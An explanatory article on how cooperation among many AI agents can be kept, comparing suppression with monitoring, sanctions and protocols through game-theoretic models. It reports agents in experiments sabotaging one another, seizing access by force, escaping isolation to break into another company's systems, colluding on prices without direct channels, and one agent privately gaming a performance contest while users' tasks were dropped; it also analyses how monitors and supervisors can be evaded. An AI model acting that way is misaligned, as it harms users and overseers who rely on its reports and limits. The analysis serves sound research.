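# Cooperation among many AI agents: the mechanisms and how their costs grow

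## What cooperation among many AI agents means

Cooperation among AI agents means that several AI systems in a shared environment act in ways that leave all of them better off than if each chose without regard to the rest. An *agent* is an AI system that chooses and carries out actions over many steps toward a goal that a person or company has set for it. Such agents write code in the same repositories, buy and sell in the same markets, and share servers and network links. Order among them can come from *suppression*, in which someone disables, isolates or overpowers agents regardless of what they would have agreed to. It can also come from arrangements that sustain cooperation, such as monitoring under agreed rules, reputation, contracts, shared norms and conventions. Every arrangement takes resources, and the amount depends on the number of agents that interact (n, from here on) and on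 how capable they are.

Cooperative AI studies how AI can help people and machines find ways to improve their joint welfare. This includes developing agents that have the skills to cooperate and creating tools and institutions that foster cooperation. *Open Problems in Cooperative AI* (Dafoe, Hughes and colleagues, 2020), written for a workshop at the NeurIPS machine-learning conference, gave the field its name and research programme. It built on decades of work on multi-agent systems and game theory.

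Cooperative AI takes the agents' goals as given. Alignment research, which tries to make an AI system pursue what its user or developer intends, deals with what Dafoe and colleagues call a vertical problem, between a machine and the person it answers to. Cooperative AI deals mainly with horizontal problems, among several parties whose preferences all count. Solving the vertical problem does not solve the horizontal ones, since two perfectly obedient purchasing agents will still compete for the last item in stock if both their owners want it. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) argues more generally that aligning each agent with its own user cannot prevent conflict when the users' interests diverge.

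### Coordination problems and social dilemmas

Suppose two agents have to exchange data, and each must pick a file format, JSON or CSV, before it learns what the other picked. Each agent gains 2 if the formats match and 0 if they differ, because then neither can read the other's files. The first number in each cell is agent A's payoff and the second is agent B's.

| | B writes JSON | B writes CSV |
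|---|---|---|
| **A writes JSON** | 2, 2 | 0, 0 |
| **A writes CSV** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

This is a *coordination problem*, a situation in which agents gain by matching their choices and no agent gains by switching alone once they match. Matching choices are therefore an *equilibrium*, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by switching alone. If both agents write JSON, an agent that switches drops from 2 to 0, so that cell is an equilibrium, and the same is true of CSV. The two mismatched cells are not equilibria, because either agent could gain 2 by switching.

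An equilibrium need not be a good outcome. If CSV lost part of the data, so that matching on it gave each agent only 1, both agents writing CSV would still be an equilibrium, because an agent that switched to JSON on its own would get 0. A group can therefore settle on the worse format, with no member having a reason to switch first.

In the original table, agent A cannot work out from the payoffs which format B will pick. If both choose at random, they match half the time. With n agents who must all match, the chance is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, which for ten agents is 1 in 512. Communication removes most of this difficulty. Hammond and colleagues observe that one agent can announce its choice and the others can follow, because the leader has no reason to lie and the followers have no reason to deviate.

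The two agents now share a network link with limited bandwidth. Each can reduce its traffic or send at full rate, and its payoff is the number of jobs it finishes per minute.

| | B holds back | B sends at full rate |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A sends at full rate** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

Whatever B does, A finishes one more job by sending at full rate (4 instead of 3 if B holds back, 2 instead of 1 if B also sends at full rate). The same is true for B. The only equilibrium is therefore for both to send at full rate and finish 2 jobs each, although they would finish 3 each if both held back. This is a *social dilemma*, a situation in which each agent gains by defecting but all are better off if all cooperate. This two-agent version is called the prisoner's dilemma.

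Even if A promises to hold back and B believes it, B's best reply is still to send at full rate. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium only if something changes the payoffs or makes an agent's later treatment depend on its current choice. Hammond and colleagues give an everyday example of the same problem. An AI assistant could reserve a table at every restaurant in town within minutes, so that its user can decide later and cancel the rest. One user gains a little freedom of choice, but if every assistant did this, nobody could find a table.

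Cooperation is impossible in games where whatever one side gains, the other loses. Such games are rarer than the prominence of chess and Go in AI research might suggest. Dafoe and colleagues cite a classification of the simplest games, in which two players each have two options and rank the outcomes from best to worst. Of the 144 distinct games, the overwhelming majority give the players some common interest. Pure opposition is even rarer with three players, since two of them can usually gain by working together, if only against the third.

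### The public goods game

The *public goods game* extends the bandwidth example to any number of agents. Each of n agents holds 1 unit, which it can keep or put into a common pot. The pot grows by a factor of r, where r is between 1 and n, and all the agents split it equally, including those that put in nothing. The unit might stand for an hour of computing time spent on a shared test suite, or for traffic that an agent holds back.

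Take one agent and suppose that k of the others contribute. Its payoff is

- (r/n)(k + 1) if it contributes, and
- 1 + (r/n)k if it keeps its unit.

Contributing rather than keeping the unit changes an agent's payoff by r/n − 1. Since r is smaller than n, this is negative for every k, so an agent that cares only about its own payoff keeps its unit whatever it expects the others to do. In the only equilibrium, nobody contributes and everyone ends with 1. If everyone contributed, each would end with r, which is more than 1.

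The dilemma exists only when r is between 1 and n. If r is below 1, contributing lowers the group's total payoff, so nobody should contribute. If r is above n, an agent gets back more than the unit it contributes even if no one else contributes, so selfish agents contribute without any mechanism. The two-agent bandwidth table is the case r = 4/3, with each payoff multiplied by three and then reduced by one.

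With n = 10 and r = 3, full cooperation gives each agent 3. One defector among nine contributors gets 1 + 2.7 = 3.7, while each contributor gets 2.7. A lone contributor among nine defectors gets 0.3.

If r stays at 3 as the group grows, the giver's return on its own unit falls from 0.3 at ten agents to 0.03 at a hundred and 0.003 at a thousand, so contributing comes closer to giving the unit away. The harm a single defector does to each of the others shrinks at the same rate. In a group of a thousand, each loses 0.003, which is hard to notice and hardly worth any one agent's effort to punish, though together they lose almost 3 units.

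That result depends on r staying fixed, which is a reasonable assumption for a resource that users divide among themselves, such as bandwidth. A bug fix in a shared code library is different, because one agent's use of it takes nothing from another's. Suppose each contributed unit is worth 0.3 to every agent, however many there are. Then r grows in proportion to n and a contributor still loses 0.7 per unit, so the temptation to defect is no stronger in a large group than in a small one. The total benefit to the group does grow with its size, and with more than three agents it exceeds the unit contributed. Whether large numbers make cooperation harder therefore depends partly on what the agents share.

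### Miscoordination, conflict and collusion

Hammond and colleagues sort the failures of multi-agent systems into three kinds, according to what the agents want and what the people around them want from the system. In *miscoordination*, agents with the same goal fail to cooperate. In *conflict*, agents with different goals fail to cooperate. In *collusion*, agents cooperate in a setting where others need them to compete, such as a market.

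A driving test illustrates miscoordination. Researchers fine-tuned two copies of GPT-3.5, now a very old language model, one on American rules, under which drivers pull to the right for an emergency vehicle, and the other on Indian rules, under which they pull to the left. The ordinary models failed in 2 of 40 simulated scenes, while the specialised pair failed in 31 because each car followed its training and together they blocked the road. The researchers deliberately gave the models conflicting rules, so the result is weak evidence of how often such failures occur in practice, but it shows that two agents can fail together even when each follows a good rule.

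In this scheme, a conflict is any outcome among agents with partly overlapping interests that could be improved for one agent without making another worse off. It need not involve hostility. Both agents flooding the link at 2 jobs each is one example. Another is the ruin of a common resource, for which Hammond and colleagues cite GovSim, a 2024 benchmark in which language-model agents fished a shared lake, grazed a common pasture or managed pollution. Even the most advanced of the fifteen models tested kept the resource from collapsing in only 54% of runs. The test used 2024 models, so it doesn't show how current ones behave.

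Collusion usually implies secrecy, and often a breach of law. For AI systems, it is more useful to define collusion broadly as cooperation among agents at the expense of people or agents outside the group, because it can be hard to attribute an intention to collude to such systems. The members of a price-fixing ring have solved a social dilemma, since each could gain by undercutting the others but none does. Reputation or enforceable promises could hold such a ring together just as they could protect a shared fishery, so a mechanism that produces cooperation is not necessarily good for anyone outside the group.

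The three failures may also change differently as agents become more capable. Hammond and colleagues expect miscoordination to fade as agents get better at communicating and at reasoning about one another, though it may persist where decisions take a split second or where sending messages takes too many resources. They warn that conflict and collusion may get worse, because there the agents' own objectives work against the result people want. These expectations come from the structure of the problems, so the evidence for them has to come from experiments.

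### Kinds of overhead, and how they grow

*Overhead* is any resource a group uses to coordinate rather than to do the task. There are several kinds, and an arrangement that reduces one often increases another.

- **Communication**: the messages that agents write and read in order to agree on who does what. For language-model agents the natural unit is the token, the fragment of text by which providers bill.
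- **Observation**: the effort of checking what agents have done, including checks on the great majority that did nothing wrong.
- **Enforcement**: the cost of imposing a sanction on an agent that broke a rule, both to the one who imposes it and in work that the punished agent no longer does.
- **Delay**: time spent waiting for a reply, an approval or the slowest member of the group.
- **Lost variety**: good alternatives that nobody tries because everyone follows the same plan.

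Lost variety is the easiest drawback of cooperation to overlook because it doesn't appear on any bill. Suppose ten agents try ten unrelated methods on a problem, each with a 20% chance of success. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%. If all ten agree on one method that works either for all of them or for none, the chance is 20%.

How fast overhead grows with the number of agents, n, depends on which agents must deal with each other. Writing a rule takes the same effort whether ten agents will follow it or ten thousand, so that effort is *constant* in n. Checking each agent once is *linear*, since doubling the agents doubles the checks. If every agent must reach a separate understanding with every other, the effort grows with the number of pairs. Each of n agents has n − 1 possible partners, but multiplying the two counts every pair twice, so there are n(n − 1)/2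 pairs. This growth is *quadratic*, because for large n the count is close to half of n squared.

| Agents (n) | One rule, written once | One check per agent | One agreement per pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | 10 | 45 |
| 100 | 1 | 100 | 4,950 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 499,500 |

If each agent needs only one check, the work per agent stays the same at any group size. But if every pair of agents needs an agreement, each agent has to make 9 agreements in a group of ten and 999 in a group of a thousand. If each agreement took 500 tokens, the thousand agents would use about 250 million tokens before starting the task.

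This is why having a leader announce a file format reduces communication so much. In a group of a thousand, 999 messages replace 499,500 pairwise agreements. If the leader sends them one at a time, the last agent hears after 999 steps, but if every agent that has heard tells one that has not, the informed group doubles at each step and includes all thousand after ten, with no extra messages. The reduction depends on followers having no wish to deviate. In a social dilemma, somebody must also check that they complied, so observation and enforcement take up part of the effort the group saved on communication.

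### How many agents run today

AI companies already run groups of this size. Anthropic had about 30,000 agents doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to a company blog post of 17 September 2026 reported in CNA's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work*. OpenAI's *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data* (21 October 2026) reports that the company and two partners, PerturbAI and Scripps Research, ran thousands of agents in parallel on data from millions of brain cells. The search took 32 minutes, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI unleashed thousands of AI agents to study a Parkinson-like disease*.

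The number of agents that run at once is an upper limit on n, which counts only those that interact. Thirty thousand agents make up about 450 million pairs, but Anthropic's figure doesn't imply that more than a tiny fraction of those pairs ever interact. Agents that search separate parts of a dataset may need no contact until someone merges their findings, and the amount of communication then grows roughly in proportion to the number of agents. Large groups of agents do sometimes work together more closely. Understanding AI's *Why agent swarms could be the next “scaling law”* reports that OpenAI announced in September 2026 that 10,000 agents had worked together to solve a famous mathematics problem in a few days. It adds that OpenAI now trains some of its models alongside other agents, with tools for messaging one another, and warns that such swarms may be prone to groupthink, a form of lost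 variety.

Anthropic's figures also give some idea of how much work it takes to monitor agents at this scale. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that an automatic monitor screens every action before an agent carries it out, usually within seconds. In August it analysed more than a billion decisions and blocked about one in 47,000, or more than 21,000 in the month. A second system reviews activity afterwards and flags roughly 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated checks, of which about 50 reach a person. The automated checks can grow with the agents' activity as long as someone pays for the computing. Human attention is much harder to add, and people already see only about one in 2,000 of the flagged transcripts.

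## Suppression and the case for alternatives to it

The main attraction of suppression is that a company can stop agents without knowing what they were doing or persuading them of anything. Even if its staff can read only about fifty transcripts a week, it can still stop every agent on its platform. Suppression takes three forms.

- **An operator disables or isolates agents.** The company that runs them ends their processes, withdraws their credentials or cuts their network access.
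- **One agent overpowers its rivals.** An agent with enough control over a shared machine locks the others out and carries on with its own task.
- **Someone forbids contact between agents.** The agents keep working, but they have no channel on which to plan anything together.

Forbidding contact, which seems the mildest form of suppression, deprives agents of a means of cooperating as well as conspiring. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), agents managed job queues for a system with limited bandwidth. With no way to coordinate, they flooded it with automatic requests, and in one run it received 2.4 million requests and accepted 117 jobs. A ban on messages also doesn't reliably prevent coordination. When Anthropic had agents sell the same product at the same cost and removed every direct channel between them, they still matched prices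 to the penny by reading a public listings board. Isolation can also fail. In July 2026, supposedly isolated agents in an OpenAI test exchanged messages and broke into another company's systems.

### How suppression differs from a sanction

A *sanction* is a penalty imposed on an agent for a specified breach, after which the agent may keep participating. Suppression can involve the same technical act, so the two differ in why the act is taken and what happens afterwards.

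Suppose a shared server has a published limit of 100 requests a minute, and any agent that exceeds the limit is barred for an hour. This ban is a sanction, because the agent could have avoided it by keeping to the limit and gets its access back. If the operator instead bars every agent for an hour because traffic is heavy, that is suppression, since agents that kept to the limit lose access too. A short exclusion can therefore be suppression, such as when an operator freezes an agent while investigating a fault the agent may not have caused.

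Removing an agent that keeps breaking the rules is harder to classify. If the operator permanently bans an agent after its tenth breach, the ban is suppression under the definition used here, because the agent cannot come back. But the threat of a ban works like a sanction on the remaining agents, each of which can keep its place by obeying the limit. A system of rules can therefore have suppression as its last step and seldom use it, provided the milder penalties work.

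Blocking a single action, as the automatic monitor on Anthropic's internal platform does, prevents a breach without punishing or removing the agent.

An agent that faces a sanction can improve its position by behaving better. But if an agent will be shut out whatever it does, it gains nothing by behaving well, and evading the operator may be the only way left to complete its task.

### The argument for alternatives

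The case for cooperative mechanisms on grounds of cost has three premises:

1. Suppression becomes more expensive as the agents to be suppressed grow in number and capability.
2. Monitoring, reputation, contracts, norms and conventions become more expensive more slowly.
3. These mechanisms hold even when each agent pursues its own goal.

If all three premises are true, then beyond some number of agents and some level of capability, keeping order takes fewer resources through cooperation than through suppression. Suppression may still take fewer resources in small groups, and the argument doesn't rule it out in an emergency. The argument needs the premise about agents' own goals because switching an agent off works whatever the agent wants. An arrangement that depended on goodwill would be a poor replacement, however few resources it took.

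An operator may consider only its own effort when judging a suppression measure. Even if that effort is small, the total burden can be large, because it includes the resources agents use to resist and the work that suppressed agents no longer do.

### What a fight among equals costs

The cost of suppression is easiest to calculate when equally strong agents try to overpower one another. The standard model is the *Tullock contest*, which the economist Gordon Tullock devised to describe lobbyists who spend money to win a government favour. Here the prize is sole control of a shared resource, worth V to the winner. Each of n agents decides how much to spend on the fight, and loses that amount whether or not it wins. Its chance of winning equals its share of the total spending.

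Take one agent that spends x while its rivals together spend Y. Its expected payoff is

V · x/(x + Y) − x.

The agent should raise its spending until one more unit brings in exactly one unit of expected prize. Setting the derivative to zero gives

V · Y/(x + Y)² = 1.

Since the agents are identical, they all spend the same amount in equilibrium. The rivals' total is then Y = (n − 1)x, and the condition becomes V(n − 1)x/(n²x²) = 1. Solving for x gives the spending of each agent, and multiplying by n gives the total:

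- each agent spends V(n − 1)/n²
- all the agents together spend V(n − 1)/n.

Each agent wins with probability 1/n and spends V(n − 1)/n², so its expected net gain is V/n − V(n − 1)/n² = V/n². *From Monopoly to Competition* (2021) gives a general formula for Tullock contests that yields the same figure.

| Agents (n) | Each spends | All spend together | Left for the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.25V | 0.50V | 0.50V |
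| 3 | 0.22V | 0.67V | 0.33V |
| 10 | 0.09V | 0.90V | 0.10V |
| 100 | 0.0099V | 0.99V | 0.01V |

With two agents and a prize of 100, each spends 25 and expects to gain 25. If they agreed to spend 5 each, each would expect to gain 45. But either could then raise its spending to 17, have a 77% chance of winning and expect to gain about 60. The fight is therefore a social dilemma, and a promise to hold back isn't enough to end it.

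Economists call the share of the prize that contestants use up in fighting *rent dissipation*. It rises with the number of agents, as the argument for alternatives requires, but most of the rise comes while that number is small. Going from two agents to ten adds 0.4V to the total used up, while going from ten to a hundred adds only 0.09V, and the total never exceeds V. The amount each agent uses up falls as agents are added. The total grows without limit only if the prize grows with n, as it might if the winner gained control of every other agent's computing time.

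This ceiling also limits how much a cooperative mechanism can save. If the agents shared the resource equally or drew lots for it, they would save the V(n − 1)/n they would otherwise spend fighting over it. Suppose the prize is worth a million tokens of computing. Ten agents would save 900,000 tokens, enough for 90,000 tokens of checks per agent or 20,000 tokens of negotiation per pair. A thousand agents would save 999,000 tokens, which is 999 per agent but only 2 per pair. If every pair needed a 500-token agreement, the agreements would use about 250 times as many tokens as the prize is worth. So for a fixed prize and a large group, the premise that the overhead of cooperative mechanisms grows more slowly is false for any mechanism that works pair by pair. Even a single check per agent has to use fewer tokens as the group grows.

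Other versions of the contest give different totals. In the basic version, an agent that spends twice as much as its rival is twice as likely to win. A more general version raises each agent's spending to a power τ before comparing the amounts, so a higher τ makes a small lead more decisive. Total spending becomes τV(n − 1)/n, as long as that is less than V. With τ = 2, two agents use up the entire prize. *From Monopoly to Competition* states that the same happens for any number of rivals once τ is 2 or more. A high τ may describe fights over computer systems better than the basic version does, because the first agent to lock the others out can take everything.

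If τ rises beyond the point where the agents use up the whole prize, they no longer have a stable level of spending. According to *Suppression and Empowerment in Contests* (2026), Tullock dealt with this breakdown only by biasing the contest or restricting entry. For AI agents, either remedy would need an operator with authority over all of them, and restricting entry is itself a form of suppression.

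In the basic contest, agents use up the same fraction of the prize whatever its size. *Success functions in large contests* (2024) analyses a model in which costs rise with the square of effort, and there the fraction increases with the value of the prize. *On Rent Dissipation in Dynamic Multi-battle Contests* (2026) proves that expected total spending in a contest made up of several battles stays below the value of the prize. The upper bound depends on the smallest number of battles in which someone can win, and it approaches the full prize as that number grows. Agents that can keep undoing one another's work may therefore waste nearly the whole value of the prize.

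### When suppression is cheap

None of these results shows that suppression requires more spending when agents are more capable. If every agent becomes twice as effective per unit spent, each one's chance of winning and its spending stay the same. Spending depends on the difference in strength between the agents.

Suppose one of two rivals gets *a* times as much force as the other from each unit it spends. By the same steps as before, each rival spends *Va*/(1 + *a*)², and the stronger one wins with probability *a*/(1 + *a*).

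| Stronger agent's advantage (a) | Its chance of winning | Both spend together |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (equal) | 50% | 0.50V |
| 3 | 75% | 0.38V |
| 10 | 91% | 0.17V |
| 100 | 99% | 0.02V |

A weak rival has little reason to put much effort into a fight it will probably lose, and the strong agent needs little effort to beat it. *Two-Stage Asymmetric Tullock Contests with Cost Shifters and Endogenous Continuation Decision* (2025) gives formulas for a version with rising costs of effort. If the stakes and costs are equal, these formulas also imply that both sides make less effort as the advantage grows.

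Adding rivals barely changes this. An agent with a tenfold advantage spends about 0.083V against one weaker rival and 0.089V against nine, and still wins about 90% of the time. The premise that suppression takes more resources as capability grows therefore holds if the suppressed agents are catching up with the suppressor, but if the suppressor is pulling ahead, suppression takes fewer resources.

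An operator with a single control point may not have to fight its agents to stop them. If one company runs 30,000 agents through one login service, it can stop them all with one command, which takes no more effort than stopping thirty. More capable agents are no harder to stop this way, unless they can get around the control. In this case, the premise that suppression takes more effort as the number of agents grows is false, at least for the act of stopping them.

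Stopping a whole group of agents loses more work as the group grows. Suppose ten agents in a group of a thousand are damaging a shared database, and the operator stops the whole group for three hours. That loses 3,000 agent-hours of work, 2,970 of them from agents doing nothing wrong. If the operator knew which ten to stop, it would lose only 30. Identifying them could therefore save up to 2,970 agent-hours, or about three per agent in the group, so even an operator with complete control over its agents has a reason to audit them.

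Suppression also requires a control point. When agents from many companies trade in one market, each company can switch off only its own agents. Stopping all of them requires either an agreement among the companies or someone powerful enough to stop them without one.

### Three agents with incompatible instructions

Anthropic tested what happens when agents that could overpower one another are left to settle a conflict by themselves. Researchers gave each of three copies of the same Claude model its own machine and told it to rewrite a shared program that ran on a fourth machine. One copy had to use Rust, another Go and the third TypeScript. At first, none of them knew that the others existed. The researchers ran 120 episodes of up to four hours each for every model they tested.

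Agents running on every model soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose, and began to sabotage one another's work while protecting their own. The researchers sorted the endings into four groups:

- **Force**: one agent settled the conflict by taking away the others' access.
- **Passivity**: all but one of the agents gave up and refused to continue.
- **Truce**: all the agents agreed on a resolution, such as standing down.
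- **Not settled**: the conflict was still going on when the episode ended.

With Mythos 5, one of the newer and more capable models, about 118 of the 120 episodes (98%) ended in a truce. Most episodes with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or were never settled, and each model left dozens unresolved. Opus 4.8 and the Mythos models mostly reached some kind of settlement within two hours.

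In many of the truces, the agents worked out that the others had conflicting instructions rather than hostile intentions. They apologised in notes attached to the code, undid what they had done to one another and asked for a human to intervene.

The 98% figure for Mythos 5 can include episodes in which agents used force, because the classification records only how a conflict ended. In some episodes with Mythos 5 and its predecessor, Mythos Preview, one agent locked out the others and later reversed the lockout, after which all three agreed to a truce. Anthropic concludes that models that are better at carrying out tasks don't necessarily coordinate better, and may resort to force sooner.

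A truce could also leave the users worse off than they expected. In several episodes, Mythos 5 agents agreed to write a version in each language, compare their performance and keep the winner. The Rust agent had reasoned privately that Rust would probably win, and one trace of its reasoning included a reminder to be "careful not to be seen as metric shopping". The other two agents accepted the result and abandoned their users' tasks. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* (2026), a commentary on the experiment, argues that the agents had taken over a decision that belonged to the users. No outcome could have given all three users what they asked for, but a request for human help, unlike the performance contest, left the choice with people.

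The commentary also makes the case for central control, since a coordinator with real authority could have prevented the fight by choosing one language before any work began. A job title alone doesn't provide that authority. In another of Anthropic's experiments, groups of agents built a computer game together, and naming one agent chief executive made little difference. *The Agents Called a Truce. Why Did the Users Still Lose?* attributes this to the chief executive having no power to cancel work, control a budget or refer unclear instructions to a person.

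The experiment cannot show how often such fights happen in practice. Anthropic based it on behaviour it had seen in real use, but the researchers created the conflict deliberately and gave the agents enough access to lock one another out. All the agents in an episode were also copies of one model, which may have made it easier for them to understand each other and agree. The experiment also doesn't test whether fights use more resources in larger groups, since every episode had three agents.

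It gives little support to the premise that cooperative mechanisms hold when agents pursue their own goals. Every truce required at least two of the three agents to set aside the task they had been given. Nothing bound them to the agreement, so an agent more determined to finish its task could have broken the truce as soon as the others stood down.

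## Monitoring and sanctions under a shared protocol

A truce like the ones in Anthropic's experiment lasts only while every agent prefers to keep it. Monitoring and sanctions can give agents a reason to keep it, even if they care only about their own tasks. *Monitoring* means observing agents under agreed rules, so that someone can trace a breach to the agent that committed it. The amount of checking needed depends on how heavy the penalties can be, who does the checking, and whether agents can escape a penalty by changing their names.

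### What a monitoring protocol needs

Suppose the shared server with the limit of 100 requests a minute now serves agents from several companies. Enforcing the limit requires a persistent identity for each agent, a record of its actions, a way to establish who breached the limit, a sanction and a way to appeal. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (Chan, Wei and colleagues, 2025) describes technical systems outside the agents that could supply most of these.

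In the scheme Chan and colleagues propose, an agent ID identifies one *instance*, meaning a running copy of a model with its own user, history and tools. Thousands of instances may run on the same model, so barring the model would bar them all. But a user can delete an instance and start another, so a penalty has little effect unless it reaches the person or company behind the agent. They therefore propose *identity binding*, which links an agent to a legal identity much as a number plate links a car to its driver. An intermediary could keep that identity private and disclose it only when someone has a claim, but this still means collecting personal data, which could leak. An ID could also cover any helpers an agent creates, so that the agent can't get around a request limit by splitting 300 requests a minute among three helpers.

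The server can log requests by itself, but a log written after an action may miss it if the agent crashes or hides what it did. *LogAct* (2026) describes a system in which an agent writes each action to a shared log before carrying it out. Other components read the entry, vote on whether the action is safe, and approve or cancel it. This delays every action, and the number of log entries grows in proportion to the number of actions.

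If every agent has an ID, attributing a breach means matching a log entry to an ID. Internet addresses are a poor substitute because they change and several users can share one. *Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) proposes a way to trace unregistered agents to their owners. An investigator plants distinctive text, called a canary, in material the agent reads, and the company that supplies the agent searches for it. Some canaries survive paraphrasing, and an agent that filters them out does its own task worse. The method needs the supplier's help, so it is of little use against someone who runs an agent on their own machine.

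The sanction might be a fine, a lost deposit or an hour without access. An operator can also reverse what the agent did, which Chan and colleagues call a *rollback*. They warn that easy rollbacks could make owners less careful, because somebody else then bears the consequences of mistakes.

An appeal matters because the agent may not be at fault. Another agent may have hijacked it with instructions hidden in a message, or the log may be wrong. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests that an auditor could certify that an agent had been hijacked, as grounds for undoing a transaction, though its catalogue has no separate entry for appeals.

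Who can put these measures in place depends on who controls the agents. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, a report for the Australian government, distinguish three settings. A single organisation can impose rules on all its own agents, while several organisations in a shared environment have to agree on them. The open internet has no central authority to impose rules. *Cooperative Infrastructure*, a course unit from the Cooperative AI Foundation, suggests a mixed arrangement in which governments could provide the IDs and leave enforcement to the agents, which would refuse to deal with any agent that has no verifiable ID or has a history of bad behaviour.

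### What current agent protocols supply

Two widely used protocols cover only part of this list. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in late 2024, gives agents a standard way to use tools and data. Agent2Agent (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025 and handed to the Linux Foundation that June, lets agents find one another and delegate tasks.

An agent on A2A publishes an *Agent Card* that lists its identity, skills, address and login requirements. According to *A2ABreak* (2026), a security analysis of the protocol, the card is the only basis for trust between two agents, yet each agent writes its own and signing it is optional. According to a guide from the Agentic AI Foundation, the signer puts the card into a standard form and signs it with a private key. Anyone reading the card can then check the signature with the matching public key, and the check fails if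 the card has changed since it was signed. A valid signature doesn't prove that the listed skills are real or that the agent has behaved well.

A certificate from an outside auditor could provide more assurance if the auditor does its job. Chan and colleagues cite TRUSTe, a company that certified websites' privacy policies, often without making any checks. One study found that sites with its certificate were significantly less trustworthy than sites without it.

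Kang and Diponegoro (2026) compared five agent protocols in *Governance Gaps in Agent Interoperability Protocols* and found that neither MCP nor A2A specifies a log that reveals tampering. MCP's structured tool results help reconstruct events, and an official A2A extension labels related messages so that a task can be followed from agent to agent. But neither protocol has a procedure for removing a member or referring a dispute to a person, so a group that wants sanctions and appeals has to build them itself. It could do this through A2A's extensions, though Kang and Diponegoro found that nobody had yet proposed one for governance.

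A2A also doesn't pass on the limits of an agent's authority, according to *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026). If a user lets an agent spend $50 and the agent delegates the purchase, the protocol doesn't apply that limit to the second agent or settle who is liable if the second agent spends $500. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports a similar imbalance across the field, where developers are converging on ways to attribute actions to agents but the means of detecting and remedying harm are less mature.

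### When a penalty deters

Suppose an agent gains g from a breach, the chance of detection is p, and the penalty is F. Breaking the rule then brings g − pF on average, while complying brings nothing extra. The agent complies if

pF ≥ g, or equivalently F ≥ g/p.

If audits catch 5% of breaches, the penalty has to be at least 20 times the gain from a breach to deter it, because an agent commits 20 breaches on average for each one caught. If the operator doubles the penalty, it can halve the number of audits.

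An agent can lose only what it or its owner has at stake, such as a deposit or future access to the server. This limits how far the operator can reduce checks by raising penalties. If the most an agent can lose is 5g, the operator has to catch at least 20% of breaches. If the agent can lose less than g, even certain detection won't deter it.

Mistakes raise the necessary penalty. Let p now be the chance of an audit, which catches a real breach with probability d and wrongly blames a compliant agent with probability e. A compliant agent loses peF on average, and one that breaks the rule ends up with g − pdF. Complying is the better choice if

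p(d − e)F ≥ g.

With p = 5%, d = 90% and e = 10%, the penalty must be at least 25g. In a group of a thousand agents that all comply, the operator audits 50 each round and wrongly punishes about five of them. If appeals lower the rate of wrongful blame to 1% without letting any guilty agent off, the minimum penalty falls to about 22.5g, and the operator punishes an innocent agent once every two rounds on average. Appeals therefore strengthen deterrence as well as protecting the innocent, because an agent has less reason to comply if it may be punished anyway.

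None of these conditions contains n, so an operator can use the same audit rate and penalty in a group of any size. This holds as long as g stays the same and the operator's auditors can still recognise a breach by agents that may be more capable than they are.

### What it costs to check a thousand agents

In *mutual checking*, every agent checks every other, so a thousand agents make 1,000 × 999 = 999,000 checks. Each pair counts twice because A checking B is separate from B checking A. With *random audits* at a rate of 5%, an auditor checks 50 of the thousand agents.

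In a *hierarchy*, each supervisor watches ten agents. One hundred supervisors watch the thousand workers, ten watch those hundred, and one at the top watches the ten. That makes 111 supervisors and 1,110 checks. The table assumes each check takes 2,000 tokens.

| Arrangement | Checks per round | Checks per worker | Total tokens | Growth with n |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mutual checking | 999,000 | 999 | 2 billion | n² |
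| Hierarchy of supervisors | 1,110 | 1.11 | 2.2 million | n |
| Random audits at 5% | 50 | 0.05 | 100,000 | n |

With mutual checking, 999 other agents watch for each breach, so detection is close to certain and a penalty just above g is enough to deter it. Random audits use about one twenty-thousandth of the tokens but need a penalty of 20g, which may be more than an agent can lose. Audits also work only through deterrence. If an agent breaks the rule anyway, 95% of its breaches go undetected, so audits are poorly suited to settings where a single breach could do lasting damage.

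In a hierarchy, supervisors watch everyone, so penalties can stay low, but information can be lost at each level. If every supervisor passes on 90% of the breaches it should report, about 73% reach the top of a three-level hierarchy. A million workers would need six levels, and only 53% of breaches would reach the top. The supervisors, who make up a tenth of all the agents, also do none of the group's actual work.

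Supervisors may neglect their work, too. A supervisor that reports "no breaches" without looking saves ten checks, or 20,000 tokens. If an auditor repeats its work 5% of the time, the deterrence condition requires a penalty of at least 400,000 tokens for skipping it. The upper levels of the hierarchy exist partly to monitor the supervisors below them, but no agent monitors the supervisor at the top. A person could, but only with the information that the lower levels have passed up.

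Monitors may be able to watch fewer agents without relying on chance. *Robust Agent Teams via Socially-Attentive Monitoring* (Kaminka and Tambe, 2000) found that a simple algorithm could detect every failure of teamwork, with no false alarms, by monitoring only key members of a team. But agents working as a team have little reason to hide a failure, while an agent deliberately breaking a rule would try to do so where nobody was watching.

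### Paying a team when its output is hard to measure

Sometimes an operator can observe what a team produces but not what each agent did. It can still reward the agents according to the joint result. *Monitoring Teams of AI Agents* (Ray, 2025) models how large such a team should be and how strongly its reward should depend on the result.

In the model, each agent chooses how much effort e to make, at a cost of ½ce². Each unit of effort is worth q to the operator, who sees only a noisy measure of the team's total effort. Every agent receives a fixed sum plus a bonus b for each unit measured, and responds by making an effort of b/c. A higher bonus brings more effort, but it also makes pay depend more on measurement error. Agents need compensation for that risk, which for an AI system could mean the chance that low pay exhausts its computing budget. If V(n) is the variance of the error and ρ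 is the agents' aversion to risk, the best bonus is

b = q/(1 + ρcV(n)),

and the operator's profit is nqb/(2c).

Ray assumes that the variance grows faster than the number of agents. Suppose, for example, that ρcV(n) = n²/100. In units of q²/(2c), profit then rises from 0.99 with one agent to a maximum of 5 with ten, and falls to 4 with twenty and 0.99 with a hundred. With a hundred agents, the measure is so noisy that the operator can offer almost no bonus, and the agents make almost no effort.

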